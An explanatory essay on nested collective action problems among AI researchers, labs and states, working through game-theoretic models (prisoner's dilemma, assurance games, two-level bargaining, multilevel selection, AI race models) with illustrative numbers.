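# Nested collective action problems in AI safety: researchers, labs and states

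## Three levels of one problem: researchers, labs and states

In a collective action problem, every member of a group would be better off if all cooperated, but each can gain by not cooperating. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), the companies or "labs" that employ them, and the states that host the labs all face such a problem over safety. Many of them would like the development of powerful AI to go more slowly or more carefully. But any of them that slows down alone may just hand the work, the market or the military advantage to someone else.

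The three problems are also nested, because labs are made up of researchers who disagree with each other, and states contain labs that compete. An agreement at one level therefore raises or lowers what people at the other levels stand to gain from restraint. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a survey of the research literature, found broad agreement that competition undermines safety precautions. The disagreement is mainly about whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

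### Public goods and free riders

Economists call a good public if nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for anyone else. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate and a low risk of world war as examples. Ocean fish are not a public good because catching them leaves fewer for others, and a satellite network is not one because its owners can shut out people who don't pay. Protection from an AI catastrophe is a public good, like a stable climate. A company pays for its own safety measures, but everyone benefits from them, including its rivals.

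That invites free riding, which means enjoying a good while leaving others to provide it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the incentive is strong when what each member gets depends mostly on the others, when members lose more by contributing than they gain, and when one member's choice hardly affects anyone else's. These conditions don't always hold, and an actor with enough at stake may provide the good alone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might sometimes do this for AI safety, but add that uncoordinated action by great powers can also contribute to a race.

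The number of parties also affects how easily they cooperate. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, because each sees that the project will fail without him, but a thousand neighbours cannot. By that measure, states should find cooperation easiest and researchers, who number in the thousands, hardest. The order reverses if cooperation depends on Thomas Hobbes's remedy, a sovereign strong enough to punish defectors. A government can fill that role for its labs, and an employer can fill it for researchers (if the employer wants restraint at all), but governments have no authority above them.

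De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, reviewed what people had written on the subject and found it poorly grounded in the wider social science. Their classification, which de Neufville (2021) also sets out in a shorter summary, rests on three questions:

- Do individual and collective interests diverge, as in a race, or mostly align, as when developers want a common platform?
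- Can suppliers exclude people from the good, and does use deplete it?
- Does the outcome depend on one actor's effort or on the efforts of many?

Applied to AI safety, the last question has different answers for research and restraint, which people often lump together. If one lab discovers a better way to supervise AI models and publishes it, every lab can use it. Restraint works only if every lab at the frontier takes part. If four leading labs pause and a fifth carries on, the fifth will eventually reach the level of capability at which they paused. The time this takes is the four labs' *lead*, and once it runs out they must either resume or fall behind.

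The review covers near-term races for military applications and long-term races towards AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general. De Neufville and Baum note that a race can also bring useful systems sooner, so they do not treat every race as dangerous. They consider regulation, markets and community self-organisation as remedies, and expect that a mix of them will be needed at different scales.

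### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games

Two games that are easy to confuse differ in whether a lab would hold back if it were certain that its rivals would. In both tables, A and B each choose to hold back or to race, and each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are only illustrative.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
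| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by showing restraint and 2 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Trust doesn't help, because a player who is sure of the other's restraint still does better by racing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* states the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone.

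**Assurance game (or stag hunt)**

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now R is larger than T. Each player does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and both players prefer mutual restraint. They may still race if they doubt each other. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining. Restraining gives A an expected payoff of 4*p* and racing gives a certain 3, so A restrains only if *p* is above three quarters. When there are more players and any one of them can spoil the good, A needs to be very confident in each of them. If ten others are each 97% likely to restrain, independently of one another, the chance that all ten do is about 74%, which is just below the threshold, so A races.

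Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied this reasoning to AI companies while working at OpenAI. In the letters above, their rule is that a company cooperates if

*p*R + (1 − *p*)S > *p*T + (1 − *p*)P.

They derive from the formula five changes that make cooperation more likely: more trust (a higher *p*), a larger gain when everyone cooperates (a higher R), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (a higher S), a smaller gain from defecting alone (a lower T), and a worse result when everyone defects (a lower P). Liability for accidents, for instance, lowers T. Reliable information about a rival's actions can raise *p*, which may be enough to secure cooperation in an assurance game but never is in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

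Neither table covers a player who prefers an all-out race to mutual restraint. Such a player has no collective action problem with the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of climate change shows how this can vary by level. Nations that persist over time would all gain from cutting emissions together, but the old and rich people now living in them may not, since most of the harm from emissions falls on later generations. Similarly, labs may want a way out of their race even if the states above them or the researchers inside them do not.

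### The same dilemma, three times

Suppose a lab asks an engineer to build software that lets AI models run their own training experiments, and she thinks this is unsafe at the current pace. If she declines, a colleague takes over the project, the software arrives perhaps a week later, and she loses some standing and any say in the design. If everyone who could do the work declined, the lab would have to change its plans. The effect of her refusal alone depends on how hard she is to replace.

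For a lab, the equivalent is delaying a finished model for three months of further tests while rivals release theirs and win the customers. Askell and colleagues describe a race in which one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster. This improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut too. In the extreme, the companies keep cutting until winning is barely worth it, and Askell and colleagues think the problem is worse when competitors are close. Drug companies also care about speed but don't end up in this position. The most plausible reason, according to Askell and colleagues, is that regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum level of safety. Their argument assumes a real advantage to being first, which they concede may be weak, since a latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

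A state that restricts its AI industry risks seeing the industry grow elsewhere. Just Security's essay *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, observed that most states worried more about regulating too much than too little. No major jurisdiction had banned research into general AI, partly for fear of pushing it abroad. The "tragedy" in the title is that the states and companies with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in using that leverage.

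In the United States, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on safety reporting soon after taking office, and six months later the White House published an action plan titled "Winning the Race". In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount these events and argue that the rivalry with China is not a race. If they are right, the dilemma between states is milder than officials suppose. But a false belief in a race can do most of the damage of a true one, because a government that thinks restraint means defeat will act on that belief.

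### How the levels affect each other

A change at one level can *reinforce* restraint at another by reducing what actors give up when they hold back, or by making restraint easier to trust. It can also *destabilize* restraint by increasing that sacrifice or the reward for defecting. Most of the links below can have either effect.

| Link | How it can reinforce restraint | How it can destabilize restraint |
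|---|---|---|
| **Upward** | | |
| Hiring | Scarce researchers prefer careful labs, so caution attracts talent | Cautious people gather in one lab and leave the others without critics |
| Resignation | A departure costs the lab skill and reputation | The most worried people leave, and those who stay object less |
| Public statements | Officials and executives learn how widely people share a concern | Warnings about a rival's progress persuade officials to speed up |
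| Lobbying | Labs ask for rules that bind their competitors too | Labs ask for exemptions, or for rules that only they can afford |
| Industry standards | Legislators get a text that labs have already tried out | Legislators conclude that they need no law |
| **Downward** | | |
| Law | Every lab in the country loses the gain from cutting corners | Labs or their investors move abroad |
| Procurement | Agencies buy only from suppliers that document their safety work | Agencies punish a supplier for refusing a dangerous use |
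| Antitrust | Authorities permit agreements about safety | Labs fear prosecution if they agree on a delay |
| Appeals to national rivalry | Labs accept tighter security | Restraint starts to look disloyal |

States do not sit neatly above labs. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, points out that states often have reason to rely on powerful companies rather than constrain them, and argues that some AI workers are geopolitical actors in their own right. State controls can also be fragile, because one administration can negotiate safety standards and the next can abandon them, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out. States also depend on the people they govern. Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, notes that enforcing a policy costs far less when citizens approve of it and think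 officials apply it fairly.

*Spillover* is the benefit or harm that one group's internal cooperation brings to outsiders. Companies that fix prices, for example, cooperate at their customers' expense, which antitrust law is meant to prevent. Likewise, a national alliance of labs helps other countries if it shares safety research, and may harm them if it pools computing power to get ahead of them.

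*Leakage* happens when a restrained activity moves to someone the restraint does not bind, such as a colleague who takes the project, a rival that gains the customers, or a country that receives the relocated lab. Askell and colleagues thought that AI companies could generally relocate easily, and that national rules might therefore start competition between regulators instead of making development more careful.

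A *conditional commitment* is a promise to restrain oneself that holds only if named others do the same. It limits the danger of being the only one to stop. In 2018, OpenAI made a related promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. That promise depended on a rival's progress and values, and did not require the rival to restrain itself in return.

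Conditional promises are hard to rely on when nobody can check them, and *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) warns that competition gives both firms and states reason to conceal what their systems can do. Taking turns doesn't solve the problem either. In another of Hume's examples, two farmers would both gain from helping each other harvest, but the one whose corn ripens later doubts that his neighbour would return the favour. He gives no help and gets none, and both lose their crops. *The AI Risk Spectrum* similarly concludes that even a willing AI company cannot credibly promise to keep up its safety standards without outside enforcement.

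*Polycentric governance* is governance by many decision-making centres at several scales, which are partly independent but take account of one another. The idea goes back to a 1961 study of American metropolitan areas, where critics had dismissed the many overlapping authorities as chaos. Ostrom is better known for the design principles she drew from communities that manage shared resources, but she and her colleagues also later studied policing. She reports that they never found a large department that served neighbourhoods better than smaller ones in the same area.

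*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* recommends the approach for AI because domestic rules, bilateral deals and groups of labs can start before any global treaty. But Ostrom's case for the approach in climate policy relies on the local rewards of cutting emissions, such as lower energy bills, and it is less obvious how a lab would itself benefit from slowing down.

### The actors in late 2026

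The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the United States and China the two states whose choices matter most. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that government buyers and large investors also have some leverage, and that no single organisation controls the whole chain from computing hardware to deployment. The pace of development became a subject of debate because leading labs believe they may be close to automating AI research, so that AI systems would do much of the work of building their successors. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees gave this as their reason for seeking the means to pace development, which they described as deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In September Anthropic's chief executive,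 Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow their rollout of new systems, and Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that other company leaders had joined him. Automation strengthens the case for restraint by making an uncontrolled race more frightening, but it may also strengthen the incentive to race by turning a lead of a few months into a much larger gap in capability. Askell and colleagues also argued that very rapid progress makes the race more like a game played only once, in which the players lose the chance to build trust or to answer a betrayal in the next round.

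## Formal models of dilemmas inside dilemmas

Game theorists and political scientists have built several models of nested collective action problems. Most are about armies, governments or political parties, but they also give reasons to expect that solving the problem among researchers or among labs could worsen the one at the next level up.

### Two groups and one prize

*Hierarchical Prisoner's Dilemma in Hierarchical Public-Goods Game* (Fujimoto, Sagawa and Kaneko, 2016) describes two countries that fight over a resource and fund their armies with taxes. Within a country, paying tax is the cooperative choice and evading it is free riding. Between the countries, paying tax is the uncooperative choice, because it funds an arms race that leaves both worse off.

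The resource is worth M. Group 1 has N₁ members and group 2 has N₂. Each member chooses a payment x, and the payments add up to X₁ in group 1 and X₂ in group 2. A group's strength is its total payment multiplied by its size to the power α. The groups divide M in proportion to their strength, and the members of each group share its part equally. A member of group 1 ends up with

u = (M / N₁) × X₁N₁ᵅ / (X₁N₁ᵅ + X₂N₂ᵅ) − x

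The exponent α measures how much group size matters. Fujimoto and colleagues take it from Lanchester's law, a 1916 model of combat. On a narrow bridge, where few soldiers can fight at once, α is 1, and in an open field it is 2. If the groups are equally large, the size terms cancel and only the payments matter.

The prize is M however much the groups pay, so for the two groups together every payment is a waste.

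Suppose M is 100 and each group has ten members. A member who pays one more unit bears the whole cost but gets only a tenth of what it wins for her group. She therefore stops when the last unit wins the group 10, of which she gets 1. If everyone in both groups reasons this way, each member pays 0.25. The groups split the prize evenly, so each member receives 5 and gains 4.75 after subtracting her payment.

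Suppose both groups solve their internal problem, perhaps with a tax that nobody can evade. A group that decides as one keeps spending until the last unit spent adds only 1 to its winnings, and in equilibrium each member pays 2.50. The groups still split the prize evenly because their extra payments cancel out. Each member receives 5 and keeps 2.50 after paying.

If only one group organises, it contributes ten times as much as the other and takes ten elevenths of the prize. Its members keep 8.26 each, and the other group's members keep 0.83 each. Each cell in the table lists the result per member of group 1 first.

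| | Group 2 free-rides inside | Group 2 cooperates inside |
|---|---|---|
| **Group 1 free-rides inside** | 4.75, 4.75 | 0.83, 8.26 |
| **Group 1 cooperates inside** | 8.26, 0.83 | 2.50, 2.50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the groups. Group 1 does better by organising whether group 2 free-rides (8.26 against 4.75) or cooperates (2.50 against 0.83). The same is true of group 2, so both organise and each gets 2.50, when each would have got 4.75 if neither had organised. Their own members' unwillingness to contribute had protected them from this. Evolutionary theorists have noticed the same reversal, and *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (2024) points out that cooperative behaviour within a group can be selfish behaviour in a population of groups.

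In AI, a researcher who declines to work on her lab's next model is a free rider by the lab's standards, but she also slightly slows the race between labs. Similarly, a lab that stays out of a national AI programme is a free rider by the state's standards and slightly slows the race between states. A manager who persuades the researcher to contribute, or a government that unites its labs behind a common effort, solves a collective action problem within the group and worsens the one between groups.

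Very unequal group sizes can remove the dilemma. With 30 people in total and α at 2.5, it persists up to a split of 20 against 10 and disappears at 21 against 9. At 21 against 9 with M = 100, the formulas give each member of the larger group 3.68 if both groups free-ride and 3.79 if both organise. Each member of the smaller group gets 2.22 and 0.13 respectively. The larger group therefore gains from all-out competition and has no reason to want a truce.

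The smaller group, meanwhile, does slightly better by giving up. If it raises its payments, the larger group raises its own and cancels the gain, which Fujimoto and colleagues call an "excessive response". So only the larger group organises. The race then ends because that group has won, and the two together spend less than 2% of the prize on fighting. The larger group gets nearly all of the prize, with 4.64 per member against 0.13 in the smaller group. When the groups are nearly equal, both spend heavily, which fits the view of Askell and colleagues that close competition makes AI companies cut more corners.

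Several features limit how far the result applies to AI. The prize is fixed, whereas AI could create a lot of wealth or cause a disaster that destroys it. Everyone in a group behaves alike, and Fujimoto and colleagues don't explain how a group gets its members to contribute. The fixed prize matters most. In the experiment reported in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, contributions produced something of value, and competition between groups raised both cooperation and average earnings.

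### When cooperation inside a group helps outsiders

In an invented example, again with two groups of ten, the effect on outsiders can vary. A contributor gives up 1, and each of the ten members of her group, including her, receives 0.3. Each of the ten people in the other group receives *s*, which can be negative.

A member who contributes loses 0.7 on balance, so left to herself she free-rides. Her group as a whole gains 3 and pays 1, so it would like everyone to contribute. If all twenty people do, each gets 3 from her own group and 10*s* from the other and pays 1, which leaves

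3 + 10*s* − 1 = 2 + 10*s*.

General cooperation therefore benefits everyone if *s* is above −0.2. At *s* = 0.1, everyone gains 3. At *s* = −0.3, everyone loses 1, but each group still gains 2 per member from its own contributions whatever the other does. Both groups therefore contribute, and each member ends up at −1 instead of the 0 they would have had if neither group had contributed.

Values of *s* between −0.2 and 0 are awkward because a group that organises alone raises the total but harms outsiders. At *s* = −0.1, its members gain 2 each and the outsiders lose 1 each, so the outsiders have good reason to object. If both groups organise, everyone gains 1.

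The prize game above is an extreme case of a negative *s*. When both groups of ten free-ride, one more unit of payment wins 1 for each insider and takes 1 from each outsider. These gains and losses cancel, so the two groups together lose the amount paid.

A positive *s* creates a different problem. Suppose *s* is 0.1 and a contribution costs 3.5 instead of 1. It gives insiders 3 in total and outsiders 1, so the twenty people together gain 0.5. But a group that considers only its own members would lose 0.5, so it wouldn't contribute however well organised it was. Such contributions require an agreement between the groups or a subsidy from outside.

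Racing capacity looks like the negative case. If a lab's staff work together to train the next model faster, and the main effect is to win customers or prestige from another lab, the rival loses much of what they gain. Published safety research looks like the positive case because competitors can use it too. The positive case can also arise between countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that engagement between the United States and China can make systems in both countries safer, and so reduce the risk of catastrophes that spread across borders.

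Holding back a model for more testing also has a positive *s*, because outsiders face less risk and rivals gain customers. Other activities are harder to classify. Tighter security stops criminals from stealing a model but also helps preserve the lab's lead. Safety work that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and may speed up the race. In such cases the sign of *s* is an empirical question that depends on how much of the lab's gain comes at others' expense.

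### Deals abroad and votes at home

The groups in these games act as single players once they have organised themselves, but governments rarely act that way. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes a national leader as sitting at two tables, with foreign counterparts at one and ministers, legislators and interest groups at the other. Negotiators reach a tentative deal at the international table (Level I), and people at the domestic table (Level II) accept or reject it. A country's *win-set* is the set of all Level I deals that would get enough support at home in a yes-or-no vote. An agreement is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

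To put made-up numbers on his diagram, suppose two governments bargain over a figure between 0 and 100. Country A wants it high and country B wants it low. A's legislature will accept 40 or more, and B's will accept 70 or less, so any deal from 40 to 70 can pass. If B's legislature lowers its limit to 50, only deals from 40 to 50 remain, and B's negotiator does better because she has less freedom. If it lowers the limit to 30, no deal is possible.

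Domestic constraints can therefore improve a country's terms or cause the talks to fail. Putnam infers that a dictator who answers to nobody can reach agreement more easily because he has a large win-set, but can't credibly claim that domestic opposition prevents him from accepting a demand.

Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any domestic decision that a deal needs in order to work. If a government agrees with the International Monetary Fund to adopt austerity and the unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. AI labs might hold a similar veto if officials could not carry out an agreement without the labs' technical help, and researchers might hold one over the labs. Putnam notes that a deal can need several stages of ratification. A change to European farm policy needed the consent of every member government, and a coalition government might first need the consent of each of its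 parties.

He also distinguishes two ways of breaking a promise. In *voluntary defection*, a government cheats because it benefits from cheating, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In *involuntary defection*, the leader wants to keep the promise but can't get the domestic approval it requires. Threats of retaliation deter voluntary defection but do little about the involuntary kind, to which the United States is especially prone because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

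Putnam shows that domestic division can make an international agreement easier to reach. Suppose 45% of constituents would accept only deal A, 45% would accept only deal B, and the remaining 10% prefer B but would accept either. Each deal then beats no deal by 55 to 45, so either could pass. If 90% instead wanted A and rejected B, only A could pass.

Putnam's main case is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan to new efforts to reach 7% growth, and the United States to lift controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Within each government, a faction already wanted the policy that foreigners were asking for but was too weak to win alone. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt publicly resisted a stimulus that he privately favoured. Putnam concludes that neither foreign pressure nor domestic support would have been enough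 without the other. An international agreement to slow AI could come about similarly if officials in each country who wanted restraint for their own reasons used the agreement to win the argument at home.

Foreign pressure can also cause a backlash, which Putnam expects more often when the pressure comes from an adversary than from an ally. By this reasoning, Chinese calls for American restraint could weaken the Americans who want it.

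Putnam's model fits the present rivalry between the United States and China in at least one respect. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observes that in both countries the people who best understand how to test AI models often lack political authority, and those with authority lack the expertise. Even a dialogue that both leaders endorse is therefore hard to turn into lasting work. Leaders do have more room for manoeuvre than a count of domestic votes implies. *The ratification premium* combines a formal model with historical cases to show how dovish presidents can get round domestic constraints, for example through deals with other elites. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) challenges Putnam's theory with archival evidence from those talks.

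Putnam called the two tables a metaphor and left the mathematics to others. The win-set shows which agreements could be ratified at home, but not whether they would do any good, since two governments could ratify a deal that benefits them at the expense of a third.

### Playing in several arenas

In *Nested Games and Rationality*, Tsebelis (1990) argues that political choices can look like mistakes because the observer is watching one game while the actor is playing several. A move that loses in the observed game may be the best one overall.

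In Finland's presidential election of 1956, the Communists wanted Urho Kekkonen to win, but in the first round 42 of their 56 electors voted for the Socialist Karl-August Fagerholm, whom they disliked intensely. This eliminated the conservative incumbent, who would have beaten Kekkonen in the second round. Kekkonen then beat Fagerholm by 151 to 149. The Socialists could have prevented Kekkonen's win by withdrawing Fagerholm, so that Kekkonen faced the conservative, but their leaders would have had to explain to their own members why they had dropped a successful candidate. The Communist leaders could vote tactically because their party was more obedient.

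Tsebelis treats such cases as games with variable payoffs, in which events in one arena change the payoffs in another. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two labs, a lab gets 4 from racing alone and 3 from joint restraint. Suppose that some of a lab's best researchers would resign if it raced against a rival that was holding back, reducing its payoff by 2. The lab would then get only 2 from racing alone, less than from joint restraint. If the same is true of both labs, their prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

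Investors can have the opposite effect. If they penalise a lab by 2 whenever it holds back, its payoff from joint restraint is 1, while its payoff from joint racing is still 2. The lab then prefers an open race even to an agreement that everyone keeps, which game theorists call deadlock. An outsider who saw only the rivalry between the labs would not know which of the three games they were in.

Players may also try to change the rules, which Tsebelis calls *institutional design*. He distinguishes efficient institutions, which benefit nearly everyone, from redistributive ones, which benefit one coalition at another's expense. Redistributive institutions are "consolidating" when they protect those who are already winning. A safety licence that only the largest labs could afford would be consolidating, even if it also reduced risk.

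A weakness of this approach is that it can explain too much. Tsebelis concedes that nobody can in practice write down and solve a game that includes every arena, so the analyst has to choose which ones to include. An analyst who assumes that labs act rationally can nearly always find another arena in which a puzzling decision makes sense. The explanation is more convincing if the analyst names the arena beforehand and predicts what the lab will do when circumstances there change.

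### What spreads within firms and between them

People need not calculate at all for a habit to spread. It is enough that those who have it are promoted, or that firms where it is common grow. Biologists describe such processes with the Price equation, and Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies a multilevel version to firms that use AI agents:

w̄ Δπ̄ = Cov(w, π) between groups + average Cov(w, π) within groups

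Here π is a trait, which Harré takes to be performance, and w is "fitness", meaning growth or influence. A bar marks an average, Δ marks a change, and Cov is covariance, which is positive if two things tend to rise together. The first term is positive if groups with more of the trait grow faster. The second is positive if individuals with more of it gain influence over their colleagues.

For example, suppose the trait is caution. Two labs have ten researchers each, with eight careful researchers in the first lab and two in the second. Over a year, the first lab grows by 24% and the second shrinks by 24%. In both labs, hiring and promotion favour careless researchers, whose fitness is 0.2 higher than that of their careful colleagues.

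The between-group term is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, because each lab's growth differs from the average by 0.24 and its share of careful people by 0.3. The within-group term is −0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.032. Average fitness is 1, so the share of careful researchers in the two labs together rises by 0.04, from 50% to 54%, even though it falls inside each lab. If the two growth rates were swapped, so that the market rewarded the careless lab, both terms would be negative and the share would fall to about 40%.

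Harré splits the within-group term into one part for humans and one for AI agents, and adds terms for how the two affect each other. One of these added terms measures whether influential people tend to work with the better AI systems. AI agents may change the balance quickly, because a firm can copy a successful one at once, while people take years to rise through an organisation.

Harré also models rules that deter members of a firm from defecting. In his example, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma saves a player one year in jail, and the firm adds a penalty that grows with each past defection. Once the penalty exceeds one year, defecting leaves the player worse off whatever the other player does. Such rules cost money to enforce, and in the model a rule spreads among firms if the performance it produces, minus its cost, is above average.

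This measure of success leaves out effects on outsiders. A rule that helped a firm's people and AI agents race more effectively would spread just as readily as one that made them more careful. Harré's framework can therefore track whether firms are solving their internal problems, but it would need to include effects on outsiders to show whether the solutions are good for the world.

The equation is also a form of accounting. It uses only covariances, and Harré stresses that it involves no assumptions about causes. It does not predict whether careful labs will grow, and he lists measuring its human–AI terms in real organisations as an open question. He also assumes that firms mix freely, with no neighbours or networks. That assumption can matter. In the simulations of *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026), where groups play against their nearest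 neighbours, cooperation required selection among neighbours but not across the whole population.

### People who move or belong to several groups

AI researchers change employers, labs operate in several countries, and investors can own shares in competing firms. The models above mostly leave out these moves and overlaps. Fujimoto and colleagues fix the membership of each group and suggest migration as a subject for later work.

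Their formulas suggest what would happen if people could switch groups. With M = 100, α = 2.5 and two organised groups of ten, each person gets 2.50. If one person switches, each member of the new group of eleven gets 3.53, and each of the nine left behind gets 1.58. The person who moved and her new colleagues are all better off, so others have reason to follow. Members of the larger group do best when the split is 15 to 5, and beyond that point they would want to stop admitting people. By then, the prisoner's dilemma between the groups no longer exists.

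Movement between groups also affects whether cooperation can last within them. According to *Super-additive cooperation*, competition between groups sustains cooperation only under a delicate mix of conditions, including low migration. If the same people also interact repeatedly, cooperation can survive even when migration is high. Pires and Broom (2024), in *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities*, model individuals who move among communities. When people produce a public good, cooperation can last if the benefit is large enough relative to the contribution required, and having many small communities helps. Larger communities tend to support cooperation better when people divide something that already exists. Safety research is closer to producing a public good, and competition for market share is closer to dividing an existing resource, so the same reorganisation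 of the industry might help cooperation in one and hurt it in the other.

Putnam acknowledges that his model also leaves out direct alliances between interest groups in different countries. He notes that one multinational company may take part in domestic bargaining in two countries whose governments are negotiating with each other. He thinks this omission is most misleading when the issue gets little public attention and the governments negotiate often.

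In the spillover example with *s* = −0.3, an investor with equal stakes in both groups would prefer that nobody contributed, because each contribution adds 3 to one group, takes 3 from the other and costs 1. An investor with a stake in only one group wants its members to contribute as much as possible. People with ties to several labs or countries may therefore be useful allies for those who want restraint. But they can also carry one lab's methods to another, which shortens the lead that a cautious lab relies on when it slows down.

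## Models of competing AI labs in competing countries

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. "Enmity", *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, so more teams and more enmity both mean less safety. With two teams, and with μ and *e* both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50%. It rises to 67% if both teams know each other's capability, because a team with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

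In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once and never react to each other. Models from 2026 let developers choose how fast to go, and one of them adds a second country. That model is mainly about how long two rival countries could keep up a joint pause. In the model, some rules that make a country's own labs safer can also increase the danger to the world.

### When two firms hold back

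*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop their capabilities, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. A disaster can strike at any time, but only while at least one firm is above the threshold, and going further above it never lowers the risk. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

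Before that, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βB), where α > β > 0.

Its own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them, but both firms earn more if they advance together.

Suppose the two firms are level with each other and with the threshold. They can pace themselves, moving up with the threshold at speed *g* and taking no risk, or they can race at speed 1. Let λ be the hazard of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single constant rate even if the actual risk grows during the race. The outcome depends on two cutoffs:

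- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind they study keeps both on the threshold for good.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms prefer an open race to joint restraint, so they are in deadlock. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races on. If the hazard is above this cutoff, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival doesn't. Between the two cutoffs, the firms are in something like an assurance game, where each wants to slow down if the other will.

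Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 1/2 and λ = 0.9, for which the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. One firm is slightly ahead. If the follower will start pacing once it has caught up, the leader does best to slow down and let it catch up. If the follower will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down for a while and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races, although the difference is under 2%.

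If safety research is already far behind at the start, the leader races forever even when the follower is willing to cooperate, because waiting for the threshold would mean giving up too much growth and enduring a long period of danger. Two firms in this model could therefore miss their chance to slow down. Faster safety research and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain.

The weakest assumptions are probably about the threshold. It rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, and both firms always know where it is. Real labs can put more or less effort into safety, and they disagree about how much capability current methods can handle.

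Han, Pereira and colleagues had earlier found a similar middle zone in *To regulate or not* (2019), which models firms that copy successful strategies. Firms that skip safety work develop *s* times as fast but suffer a setback with probability *p*. In a short race, firms neglect safety against their collective interest if *p* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). If skipping safety work makes firms 50% faster, this range is 33% to 78%. Regulation helps only in this range, because below it the gain in speed outweighs the risk of a setback, and above it firms do the safety work anyway. To use either model, a regulator would need to know the size of the risk, which is much of what people disagree about.

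### Why labs race so fast

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster competing labs develop AI than they would under a common rule. In the model, three labs each divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems.

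These numbers, and every percentage and date below from Gan's two papers, describe a scenario and are not estimates of real risks. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes those two figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes most of the others.

Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard. If a common rule binds all the labs, they gain from delay as long as V is above the monthly discount rate *r*, which is 0.25%. A lab that chooses for itself stops slowing down much sooner, at

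V = N*r* + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, π is the prize for commercial leadership as a share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ measures how strongly an early finish improves a lab's odds of winning that prize. The N*r* part arises because a lab that delays alone takes the full loss from waiting but, with three labs, removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would remove. The rest arises because a lab that delays loses some of its chance of winning to its rivals. In the scenario, a head start of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The two parts are 0.75% and 7.5%, so a month of delay has to lower the hazard by about 8.3% before a lab accepts it, 33 times as much as under a common rule.

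The racing labs put 50% of their compute into capability research. Under the common rule that is best for them, they put in 0.06%, the takeoff period lasts 69 months, and the risk falls to 6%.

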